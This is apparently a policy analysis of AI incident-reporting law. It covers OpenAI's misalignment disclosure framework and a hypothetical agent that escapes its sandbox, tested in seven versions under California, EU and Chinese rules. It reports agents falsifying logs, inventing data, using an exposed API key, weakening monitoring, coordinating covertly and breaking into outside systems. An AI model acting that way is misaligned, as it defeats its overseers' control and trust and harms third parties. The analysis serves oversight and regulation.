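The framework does include three tiers for loss-of-control risk, which could help determine whether an event shows that catastrophic risk has increased. At the second tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A single case of an agent removing a monitor would not show that its model had reached this tier, though repeated successes might. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they are a weak baseline.

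### The misalignment disclosure framework of September 2026

None of OpenAI's procedures covered the German wiki incident, because the company did not regard it as a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. After Reuters revealed the incident, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases and promised a framework in the coming weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

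OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. An incident "need not cause harm or establish a wider pattern" to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This threshold is far lower than that of SB 53 or the AI Act, and an agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing else would meet it.

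However, a case that qualifies for disclosure may not be disclosed. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These criteria are based on how much outsiders could learn from a case, not how much damage it did, so a second case like the German wiki might rank low. OpenAI says it favours transparency when a case's significance is uncertain, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

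Any employee can flag a case, which starts the process. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases needing a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- cases needing a larger investigation, which take longer.

OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish a report, and an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders. A report describes what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

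Cases involving outsiders will generally go on the slowest track. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* explains that when a third party is affected, OpenAI's security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations take precedence over the framework. This is reasonable because publishing an unrepaired flaw could help criminals. OpenAI also assesses whether it needs to notify the third party privately before publication, which could help a victim meet its own deadlines under breach laws. But the cases of most concern to other companies therefore have no fixed publication date.

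OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work so that it could continue a task after its working memory filled up, and it put unrelated instructions in them. Some of these instructions were to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users and invent missing data. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes.

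Another model, asked for earnings figures for a California county, found an exposed API key (a password that programs use) and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A fourth model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. In one of the last two cases, models exchanged messages through an internal software repository. In the other, agents working together shared files on public websites although their task allowed only local files.

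None of the published accounts mentions an injury or a substantial loss. Most of these cases would probably never have reached a regulator under the AI incident rules, although they are useful evidence of how models get round restrictions. CNA notes that OpenAI called the reports an initial set, not a full account of known cases, and warned against using them to estimate how common the behaviour is.

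The disclosures were also slow to appear. OpenAI's announcement describes behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, 11 months before publication. The new deadlines should shorten such delays, but only after somebody flags a case.

OpenAI disclosed the October monitoring failures on 20 October, 12 business days after the first and ten after the second, ignoring public holidays. Both intervals fit the target for minor investigations, though OpenAI may have discovered or flagged the cases after the day they happened.

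OpenAI created the framework voluntarily, and missing a target in it does not by itself breach SB 53 or the AI Act. If the company repeated its commitments in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, California could penalise it for breaking them. Even if it did not, the state could cite a public promise that OpenAI routinely ignored as a misleading business practice. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

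## One event in seven versions, tested under all three laws

The following case is invented. A company called Alder trains AI models in California. During training, an agent running on its newest model leaves its test environment, finds an internet forum for climbers that anyone can write on, and posts 500 messages there. Most are notes to itself about a coding task. Alder's staff find out after two days. The agent takes nothing, and the forum's owner spends $20,000 to remove the messages and check the site.

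This is the base case, and each of the six other versions adds or changes a fact. For each law, the answer is "must report", "need not" or "arguable". The answers cover only incident reports under SB 53, the AI Act and China's cybersecurity incident rules, so a data-breach notice may still be due where the answer is "need not".

All three laws apply to Alder. It already sells an older systemic-risk model in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice and runs an online service in China. It plans to release the new model in three months. The European answers cover cases where the outsiders affected are in the EU, and the Chinese answers cover cases where they are in China. SB 53's categories do not depend on where the harm happens. The Chinese answers apply to whoever runs the damaged network, which is Alder only if its own network is damaged.

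The new model has also passed 10^26 training operations. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than that amount, so a developer could argue that a half-trained model does not yet qualify. This argument is weak because the statute also counts anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model as a frontier developer, but it could matter for an accident early in training.

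### Versions 1 and 2: the base case, and the same act by a released model

Nobody has to report the base case under any of the three laws.

Under California's law, only the deception category could apply, because nobody suffered "bodily injury" and $20,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold. Alder has found no "deceptive techniques", because the agent got out through a gap in the network restrictions and its activity log shows every message it posted.

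In the EU, the outcome depends on whether the event caused "serious harm to property". The forum works as it did before, and the clean-up bill alone is not serious harm. Posting on a site open to everyone is not a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code either. The event might be a near miss, but Alder would have to say which serious incident it nearly became, and version 7 describes one possibility. Even if the event were a near miss, Alder would not have to report it separately.

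For China, the loss has to be in yuan. At an assumed rate of 7.1 yuan to the dollar:

$20,000 × 7.1 = 142,000 yuan

This amount is less than 3% of the 5 million yuan that makes an incident reportable. The messages stayed up for two days, but the criterion for tampered websites does not apply because notes about a coding task are not "illegal and harmful information". If the agent had posted instructions for making explosives, the forum's owner might have had to report the incident.

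In version 2, Alder already sells the model, and the agent was working for a customer when it left its task. The answers stay the same. None of California's four categories mentions release, although a developer that does report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. In the EU, Alder can no longer argue that the Act does not cover the model, but the incident still caused none of the harms the Act lists. In China, the model is now a product, so Alder has to consider the separate duty to report security defects, though a tendency to post on hobby forums poses little threat to national security or the public interest.

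### Version 3: the agent falsifies its activity record

In this version, an Alder engineer has asked the agent to tidy up some code. The agent posts the same 500 messages, then deletes them from its activity log and adds false entries that show it working on the code instead. This version changes the setting as well as the log, to cover ordinary internal use, when nobody is testing the model.

Whether California requires a report is arguable, and depends only on whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The false entries are a deceptive technique used against Alder, because its staff rely on the log to see what its agents do and the entries hide the agent's conduct from them. The exemption for evaluations does not apply because the event did not happen during one.

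One argument for reporting is that an agent that can rewrite its own log can hide something much worse than forum messages. SB 53 also lists evading the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. The argument against is that 500 messages and a $20,000 bill are far from 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet even for the attack on Hugging Face. They point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so some increase in risk is nearly always present and cannot be enough to meet the condition.

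The best way to settle it is probably to check Alder's risk assessment. If the assessment lists the activity log as a safeguard, or assumes that the model cannot alter it, the event has disproved part of Alder's case that the risk is low, and the better reading seems to be that the event must be reported. If Alder already assumed that its agents might falsify logs and kept a second record out of their reach, the event is much weaker evidence against that case.

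Alder may not know enough to decide within the 15 days. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers answer such questions before they report, although reports are supposed to help answer them. But the report is short, and Alder can amend it later. If Alder decides not to file, the episode still belongs in the periodic summary of risks from internal use that it sends to Cal OES.

In the EU, Alder does not have to report. Deception is not one of the events that start a reporting deadline, although the Code's glossary, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. A regulator could call the altered log a cybersecurity breach, since the agent changed company records without permission, but the breach would be hard to call serious because it concealed only some forum posts.

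In China, any duty to report would fall on Alder, because the altered log is on its own network. Alder does not have to report, because the event meets no criterion for the "relatively major" grade. The loss is still 142,000 yuan, and an activity log is very unlikely to count as important data.

### Version 4: the agent reads the health records of 1.2 million people

The agent goes beyond the forum and logs in to a hospital group's database with a password it found online, then opens the records of 1.2 million patients. It changes nothing and sends the records to no one else.

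The hospital group must report this in China because it involves more than 1 million people. The incident is "relatively major", and the next grade starts at 10 million. The hospital group's best objection would be that reading a record does not "leak" it. This objection is weak when an AI agent does the reading, because the model runs on Alder's servers and every record it opens must be sent there. Alder's transcripts may now contain 1.2 million people's medical histories, and the hospital group would have lost control of them even if nobody at Alder looked at them.

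In Morgan Lewis's translation, the threshold is the personal information of more than 1 million "citizens". If over 200,000 of the patients were foreign nationals, the number of citizens affected would fall below that threshold, though the general criterion for threats to the public interest might still apply.

In the EU, the answer is arguable for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether anyone committed an "infringement". The number of patients easily meets the European Commission's test for scale, but the hospital group and Alder could each deny having broken an obligation. It would be surprising if both were right, because somebody left a working password online and Alder let an agent with hacking skills reach the internet.

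The second reason is that the model was still in training, so Alder can rely on the exclusion for research before release. But Alder plans to sell this model in three months, which makes the accident part of a product's lifecycle. Kennedys, a law firm, notes that a signatory's safety framework should cover all models in development as well as those on the market. This shows that a signatory's risk management extends to development, but it does not show that every accident during development is reportable. The Commission's position on escapes that affect the EU market also favours reporting.

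Alder would do better to report within five days, since breaking into a hospital database is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. If the model had already been on sale, Alder's only remaining argument against reporting would be the one about infringement, and Alder would gain little from relying on it.

In California, Alder does not have to report the event. Nobody was hurt, and reading a record does not damage or destroy it. Even if every patient's loss of privacy counted as property damage, each record would have to be worth about $833 for the total to reach $1 billion. Using somebody else's password deceived the hospital group, not Alder.

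### Version 5: the agent deletes customers' databases

This time the agent gets from its test environment to the servers where Alder stores databases for paying customers. It deletes the databases of 20 companies. Alder has no usable backups, and the companies lose $8 million between them.

Alder must report this in China:

$8 million × 7.1 = 56.8 million yuan

The incident is "major" because the loss is between 20 million and 100 million yuan. It would fall in that grade at any exchange rate from 2.5 to just under 12.5 yuan to the dollar. Alder runs the servers, so it must file the report itself within four hours.

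The threshold refers to direct economic loss, and part of the $8 million may be sales the customers expected to make later. That could lower the grade but would probably not remove the duty to report. If only a tenth of the loss were direct, the direct loss would still be 5.68 million yuan.

If the 20 customers ran their own servers and shared the loss equally, each would lose $400,000, or 2.84 million yuan, and none would reach the threshold alone. Whether anyone had to report would then depend on whether losses from one event can be added up across several networks, which is unsettled.

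In California, $8 million is 125 times too small, and nobody was injured. Alder need not report.

Whether EU law requires a report is arguable, partly because the Commission's draft guidance suits physical goods better than data. If data count as property, which seems the better reading, the harm is serious because the customers cannot restore the databases. But Alder can again argue that the Act does not cover a model in training, so "must report" would be too strong.

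If Alder does report, it probably does not need to file 20 reports. Under the Code, a signatory may include several similar serious incidents in its report on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadline.

### Version 6: a power operator loses its control system for six hours

The agent finds a password for a regional power operator's control system, logs in and changes a setting that shuts the system down. The operator's staff run the substations by hand, so no household loses electricity and nobody is hurt. The system is fully working again after six hours.

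In China, the power operator must report this if the authorities have designated it as critical information infrastructure. A complete stoppage of exactly six hours is enough for the highest grade. If the control system counts only as the infrastructure's main functions, six hours makes the incident "major" instead, but the operator must still report it.

The incident is already reportable after ten minutes, and the operator then has at most one hour to report it. The operator would therefore have to file its first report while staff were still working by hand, and the incident's grade would rise twice before they finished. According to China Law Library's translation, the report must also meet the requirements of the industry's lead regulator, if it has one.

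The time limits would not apply to an operator without that designation, and the criterion for electricity supply would not be met because the power stayed on. The operator would have to decide whether the event posed a relatively serious threat to the public interest. An outsider switching off a regional grid's control system probably poses such a threat.

In the EU, the Act and the Code lead to different results. The Act requires the disruption to be "irreversible", and this one ended the same day. Counting the six lost hours as irreversible would make every disruption irreversible and the word redundant. Alder also doesn't need to send an initial report in case the damage proves permanent, since everybody knew the outcome well before the two-day deadline.

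The Code's five-day category, for a "serious cybersecurity breach", does not mention reversibility. An unauthorised login that shut down a power company's control system easily fits those words, so the answer is arguable for Alder, which signed the Code. Alder can reply that the Code gives priority to the Act's definition of a serious incident, and that argument would probably succeed in court. For a company that had not signed, the answer would be "need not". Putting the model on sale would not settle the matter, because "irreversible" and "serious cybersecurity breach" would still conflict.

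Alder does not have to report the event in California. The agent carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded its developer's control, which are two of the routes to catastrophe in SB 53. But the statute requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and staff switched the control system back on without $1 billion in property damage. If the lights had gone out and one person had been injured in a fall, Alder would have had to consider the loss-of-control category.

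### Version 7: one person is hurt as an indirect result

In the last version, the 500 messages push older posts off the forum's front page, including a warning about a loose bolt on a popular climbing route. A climber checks the forum that morning, does not see the warning, falls and breaks a wrist.

This version is hard to decide under both California and EU law. SB 53 covers any "bodily injury", but only if the loss of control was "causing" it. The AI Act covers harm that an incident "indirectly leads to", but the harm to health must be "serious".

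In California the answer is arguable. The broken wrist is plainly a bodily injury. The climber looked at the forum and would probably have seen the warning and avoided the fall if the agent had not buried it. SB 53 does not say that the cause must be direct. But the loose bolt physically caused the fall, and the agent only removed a chance to avoid it. Alder could also argue that the legislature chose a stricter word here than in the definition of catastrophic risk, which uses "materially contribute" to cover partial causes.

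If the climber did rely on the forum, reporting is the better answer. The legislature asked for a short report, so a broad reading of "causing" adds little work for a developer. The argument weakens with each further step between the agent's action and the fall. If the climber had never used the forum and a friend had merely meant to pass on the warning, few people would say the agent caused the fall.

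If the warning is still buried when Alder learns of the accident, other climbers may be about to use the same bolt. The event could then pose an imminent risk of serious injury, and Alder would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, not 15 days.

In the EU, whether Alder must report is arguable, but only because the model was in training. If it had been on sale, Alder would have to report within 15 days. The chain of causes between the model and the injury does not rule out a report. The Commission's draft lists what serious harm to health can include, such as hospitalisation, a life-threatening injury, or temporary impairment of a body structure or function. A broken wrist fits the last of these, though a scraped knee would not. The draft is about high-risk systems, but there is no obvious reason to treat the injury differently when a general-purpose model is involved.

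Alder might never hear about the climber, and SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. But the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and social media posts, so a signatory that cleaned up the forum without reading the replies would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known.

In China, nobody has to report the event. Under the grading guide, severity depends on financial loss, personal data, outages and disruption, but not on injuries, and the forum's loss is still 142,000 yuan.

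### The results, and the questions in order

The words or numbers in the table are the ones that decide each answer.

| Version | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base case | Need not: no "bodily injury", no "deceptive techniques" | Need not: no "serious harm to property" | Need not: 142,000 yuan, below 5 million |
| 2. Released model | Need not: same words | Need not: same words | Need not: same number |
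| 3. Falsified record | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Need not: deception is not a listed harm | Need not: no reportable grade |
| 4. Health records | Need not: no "damage to, or loss of, property" | Arguable: "infringement"; model not released | Must report: 1.2 million people, above 1 million |
| 5. Deleted databases | Need not: $8 million, below $1 billion | Arguable: "property"; model not released | Must report: 56.8 million yuan, above 20 million |
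| 6. Power operator | Need not: no "bodily injury", damage below $1 billion | Arguable: "irreversible" against "serious cybersecurity breach"; model not released | Must report: six hours, above ten minutes |
| 7. Indirect injury | Arguable: "causing" | Arguable: model not released | Need not: injury is not a criterion |

The results in the California column probably apply in New York and Illinois too because, according to Arnold and Llerena, those states' laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

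These answers come from the questions below, which start with the shortest deadline because a company that began with California's 15-day rule could miss China's four-hour deadline while still working through California's law.

1. Did the event harm a network or data in China? If so, compare the loss with 5 million yuan, the people affected by a leak with 1 million, and any stoppage of critical infrastructure with ten minutes, then check the guide's other criteria. The operator of that network has between one and four hours.
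2. Was anybody hurt, or is anybody about to be? For California, ask whether the loss of control caused the injury. For the EU, ask whether the injury was serious.
3. Did the event lead to another harm on the EU's list, or to a serious cybersecurity breach? If so, or if somebody was seriously hurt, ask whether the model was on the market and, if not, whether the event affected the EU market. The deadlines run from two to 15 days for a company that signed the Code.
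4. Did the model deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring? If so, ask whether a test was designed to elicit that, and whether the event contradicts the developer's last assessment of catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days.
5. Did one incident destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property through one of the routes in SB 53? California again allows 15 days.

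## Should events without harm be reportable? Proposed triggers and objections

Under the current rules, Alder might have to tell California about one climber's broken wrist but not about an agent that read 1.2 million people's health records. Whether that makes sense depends on what the reports are for. A state can wait for damage if it only wants a record of serious cases, but to get warnings it has to require reports earlier and specify which harmless events they must cover.

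### The case for reporting

In aviation, a missed warning can be fatal. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

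The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events that hurt nobody. NASA's analysts remove the names and send out alerts about hazards such as confusing charts or runway markings. It is hard to tell how many lives this has saved, because regulators also made other changes, such as requiring airliners after the same crash to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground.

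Similarly, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether a report in May would have prevented the attack, but there is some evidence that disclosure helps other developers. Anthropic searched its test logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three break-ins of its own.

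That benefit depends on who sees the report. LawAI notes that Cal OES may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. If California required more reports and changed nothing else, Cal OES would be in roughly the position United was in in 1974, when it knew of a hazard that other airlines did not.

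The other main argument is that outsiders can't otherwise learn how often such events happen. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If a year passes without a report, lawmakers can't tell whether there were no incidents or companies decided that theirs didn't have to be reported.

Voluntary disclosure fills only part of the gap. The public knows about one harmless event because Anthropic chose to disclose it in October. According to the company, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them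 and said its systems were never compromised.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others (2026), argues that policymakers who act early on AI may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law makes companies produce evidence for later policy. The study predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential, and its summary concludes that California must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government.

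The summary also describes how incident information is sorted as a design choice that will shape California's policy for years. It does not settle whether an event that harms nobody can be serious. As an example of what other governments will want, it gives reports of models that cause serious harm within their borders. Still, a law meant to generate evidence works poorly if it yields no report on the best-known AI incident of its first year.

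A count of incidents would be hard to interpret without the number of tests. Anthropic's three cases came from about 141,000 logs, or roughly one in 47,000. A company that reported three cases from 1,000 logs would have a much bigger problem, but the count would be the same. Counts would also make companies that search more thoroughly look worse, because they would find more incidents.

### Too many reports, and words nobody can pin down

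Regulators have limited staff, and too many trivial reports could cause them to miss the important ones. For example, a California bureau that conducts criminal investigations of workplace accidents can take up only some of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases within its jurisdiction each year, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3*. The state is adding 14 positions, but the bureau will probably still have to prioritise.

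AI developers would probably send far fewer reports than that at first. California's Attorney General alleges just over 80 losses of control at OpenAI, and few companies train models above SB 53's threshold. A few hundred reports a year seems a reasonable guess, if one report can cover all 700 agents in an attack. The number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, and it would be far higher if the duty extended to every customer whose agent ignored an instruction.

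Cal OES says SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is partly an argument about volume, and it is sensible policy. If a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into giving up a password, a report would provide little information about AI. But in the Hugging Face attack, the AI company's own models were the attackers. A duty to report only what a model did would cover that attack and exclude ordinary hacking of AI companies.

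Vague wording is a more serious objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a proposed framework for frontier AI and compares the framework's term "critical safety incident" with the US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law in 2022, there was still no settled definition of what companies must report. The critique adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

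Lawmakers sometimes accept a vague reporting trigger to get an early warning. From January 2027, Californian police and fire services must report workplace accidents that involve a "serious exposure", such as a chemical release, as well as those that cause serious injury or illness. The National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1* notes that the law does not define the term and that an event may draw scrutiny even if no worker goes to hospital.

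For AI, requiring harm doesn't avoid vagueness either. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as vague as "near miss", and California's present law already requires developers to judge it. The vagueness comes mostly from asking people to estimate danger. A developer can tell whether a model entered somebody else's server without permission much more reliably than it can estimate how dangerous the event was.

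### Secrets and costs

One objection is that publishing an incident report may expose an unrepaired flaw, a victim's private data or details of a developer's unreleased model. This objection is stronger for harmless events, because publication could cause harm that the event did not.

SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, which already addresses much of this objection. Even the versions sent to the legislature and governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). However, confidential reports can still be stolen, and a state office holding descriptions of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. It would help if the developer left technical details out of the first report and supplied them later through a more secure channel.

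Reformers want more useful reports, and LawAI complains that Cal OES learns too little from the existing ones. But the state has to guard more useful reports more carefully.

Another objection is cost, mainly of monitoring rather than of filing a form. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Fortune that wider duties could protect established developers from competition by making newer ones pay for staff and monitoring technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, while asking for fewer state rules. The objection would be strong if the duty covered every AI company, but it is weaker if the duty covers only firms that can pay for 10^26 training operations. California could also limit the most expensive monitoring to large developers.

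### A reason not to look

A reporting duty applies only to what a company discovers, so it gives the company a reason to discover less. A developer that never reads its test logs, for example, never triggers SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline. The problem is worse for harmless events, because no injured person or ruined business will come forward if the developer misses them.

Even a developer that looks for problems may miss them. OpenAI had several warnings before July and didn't stop the tests. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among its main findings, along with the difficulty of encouraging companies to disclose. Agents can also make detection harder, as OpenAI found in October when two of them weakened its monitoring.

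LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A company could then not excuse a failure to report by saying it had never checked its logs. "Reasonable" would need to be defined. A regulator could ask, for example, whether the company checks connections from its test environments to outside addresses, and whether it keeps the records where its AI agents can't alter them.

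Protection from punishment would also encourage companies to report. Under the US aviation scheme, pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Herbosch suggests something similar for Europe, where a full "safe harbour" would protect companies from sanctions if they report. In a softer version, the AI Office would announce that it treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

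A full safe harbour would give AI companies too much protection. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on the aircraft and could have died, whereas an AI developer may put mainly strangers at risk. It seems fairer to prevent the report from being used as evidence, or to reduce the penalty for a company that reports promptly, while still letting victims sue.

Outsiders can also detect events that the developer misses. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and a volunteer moderator noticed the agents on the German wiki. By comparing reports from victims with reports from developers, a regulator could find out which developers were not monitoring for such events.

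### Four possible triggers

**Harm done** is the easiest trigger to apply, and the result depends on which harms the law lists. The Hugging Face attack probably doesn't meet the definition of any harm in SB 53. The bill's July 2025 version, which set no minimum loss, might have covered that attack, and also the German wiki's clean-up if it cost anybody money. A lower threshold for damage would therefore catch more events, but only after somebody had suffered a loss and only if the developer heard about it.

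**Near miss.** *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents, but it does not claim that regulators could apply its definition as it stands. It is hard to decide what could have happened. OpenAI's agents took full control of a server at a platform from which many developers download software, so it is easy to imagine them planting harmful code there. Most people would call the event a near miss for serious property damage, but it is much less clear whether it was a near miss for a billion dollars' worth.

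The wiki event is a weak candidate for a near miss, because agents that write on a neglected website are not close to causing any of the harms in the three laws. Agents able to coordinate in public might next coordinate an attack, as some of OpenAI's agents later did, but if that possibility were enough, almost any early sign of a dangerous ability would count as a near miss.

Two proposals would narrow the category. Herbosch would make near misses reportable in Europe if they indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. This requires the same judgment that makes California's deception category hard to apply. In California, LawAI would have developers report near misses and anything else that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This avoids punishing honest mistakes, but a complacent developer would report very little.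 LawAI's trigger therefore works better alongside a firmer one than on its own.

**Crossing a set boundary.** Under this trigger, a developer reports whenever its model goes beyond a set limit, regardless of the consequences. The Hugging Face attack plainly qualifies. The German wiki event qualifies if OpenAI had told its agents not to write on outside websites or communicate with one another. The agents' messages about getting round OpenAI's restrictions suggest that some such limits existed. The visa applications made by Anthropic's model also qualify, because the model was supposed to use the practice form.

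A trigger that covers crossing any boundary is too broad, because it would include an agent saving a file in the wrong folder. Such a trigger also rewards developers for setting fewer limits, since a company that never told its agents to stay off public websites would have nothing to report when they posted there.

LawAI's proposal fixes most of this by putting the boundaries in the statute. Developers would have to report a model that circumvents their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm followed. They would also have to report any theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights, and any damage to critical infrastructure or interruption of its services. The Hugging Face attack fits at least two of these triggers. The October monitoring cases probably count as circumventing controls, and so does the wiki event if the agents got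 round a restriction to communicate. The visa applications may fit none of the triggers, because a public form has no barrier to circumvent.

The meaning of "circumvention" is still open to dispute. It clearly covers an agent that looks for another route after a firewall blocks it, but not obviously one that forgets an instruction. Such disputes can often be resolved by checking the agent's logs, because they concern what the agent did.

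**Conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information.** On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also asks for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

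OpenAI presented this as a monitoring rule, and the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reports to the state. Such events would become reportable only if the wording were moved into SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Even as a monitoring rule, it would be useful because it would require developers to look for these events. Eighteen days earlier, according to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a more direct measure, a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

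Used as a reporting trigger, OpenAI's wording would easily cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents bypassed the platform's security and copied private code and data. The wording includes "could", so it would also cover a failed attempt, making it a near-miss trigger for one kind of harm.

The proposal appears not to cover the German wiki incident. Anyone could edit the site, so most of the posts bypassed no security, and the messages compromised no confidential information. The attempts to tamper with the site come closer to meeting the test, but they fail its second half unless they could have exposed something private. The October monitoring cases are also excluded because no third party was involved. Deletions by a model already on sale are excluded because the proposal covers only models in training or evaluation.

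The trigger has another gap because the word "and" makes both conditions necessary. Read literally, it would not cover an agent that broke into a power company and switched off its control system but could not read anything confidential, even though this is worse than reading confidential information. Replacing the second condition with "compromise the third party's information, systems or services" would close that gap but still leave out the wiki.

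| Trigger | Hugging Face attack | German wiki | What the developer must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Depends on the harms listed; no under SB 53 | Probably no | How large the loss was |
| Near miss | Probably yes | Probably no | What could have happened |
| Any crossing of a set boundary | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI had set the limit | What the model was allowed to do |
| OpenAI's August wording | Yes | Apparently no | Whether the conduct could expose confidential information |

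Of the four triggers, a boundary trigger with the boundaries listed in the law looks best for early warning. A developer can establish the required facts within days, and whether an event is reportable doesn't depend on whether the server an agent happened to enter was valuable.

It is less clear that every crossing needs its own report. A state could ask for a prompt report when a model enters an outsider's systems, copies its own weights or disables monitoring, and for a regular count of the other crossings. LawAI wants quarterly risk reports to replace the summaries that large developers now send Cal OES, and the new reports could include that count. The wiki event might then have appeared as one line in a table. That seems proportionate for an event that took up some tedious weeks of a volunteer's time and showed that agents could organise in public.

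### What New York and Illinois did

New York almost adopted a version of the boundary trigger. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the state legislature first passed it in June 2025, listed four kinds of event besides actual critical harm:

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorised access involving its weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
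- unauthorised use of the model.

The bill required a developer to report one of these events if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which was set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face attack would have met the first and third items. The German wiki event would have met at least the first. Both would also have had to meet the condition about risk, so the developer would have had to make much the same judgment as under California's deception category. The New York text still covered considerably more events, because it did not require the model to have deceived anyone.

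Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 now share California's definition of a critical safety incident, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Illinois differs mainly in requiring outside safety audits, and its law is the first state law to do so, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could find an event the developer had not reported, but a harmless escape is no more reportable in Illinois than in California.

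The shared definition spares companies from classifying one event in three ways, but it also means the gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack exists in all three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against prescribing how to build a sandbox, but it gives little support to a narrow definition of an incident, because transparency depends on hearing about incidents.

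### Who could change the rule

In California, only the legislature can change the four categories of reportable event, and the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover them. LawAI wants to let Cal OES add categories by regulation because, it argues, nobody can predict which kinds of event will matter next. LawAI would also extend the reporting duty to any foundation model a frontier developer builds. Public data does not show whether the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was trained above 10^26 operations, and smaller models are likely to become just as capable.

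Governor Newsom started the process of changing the definition on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 16 November, how to amend the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which should cover incidents that large developers had recently reported. Reuters had revealed the German wiki event two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had confirmed it, so the order's wording arguably covers that event too. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* mentions only the Hugging Face attack as an example.

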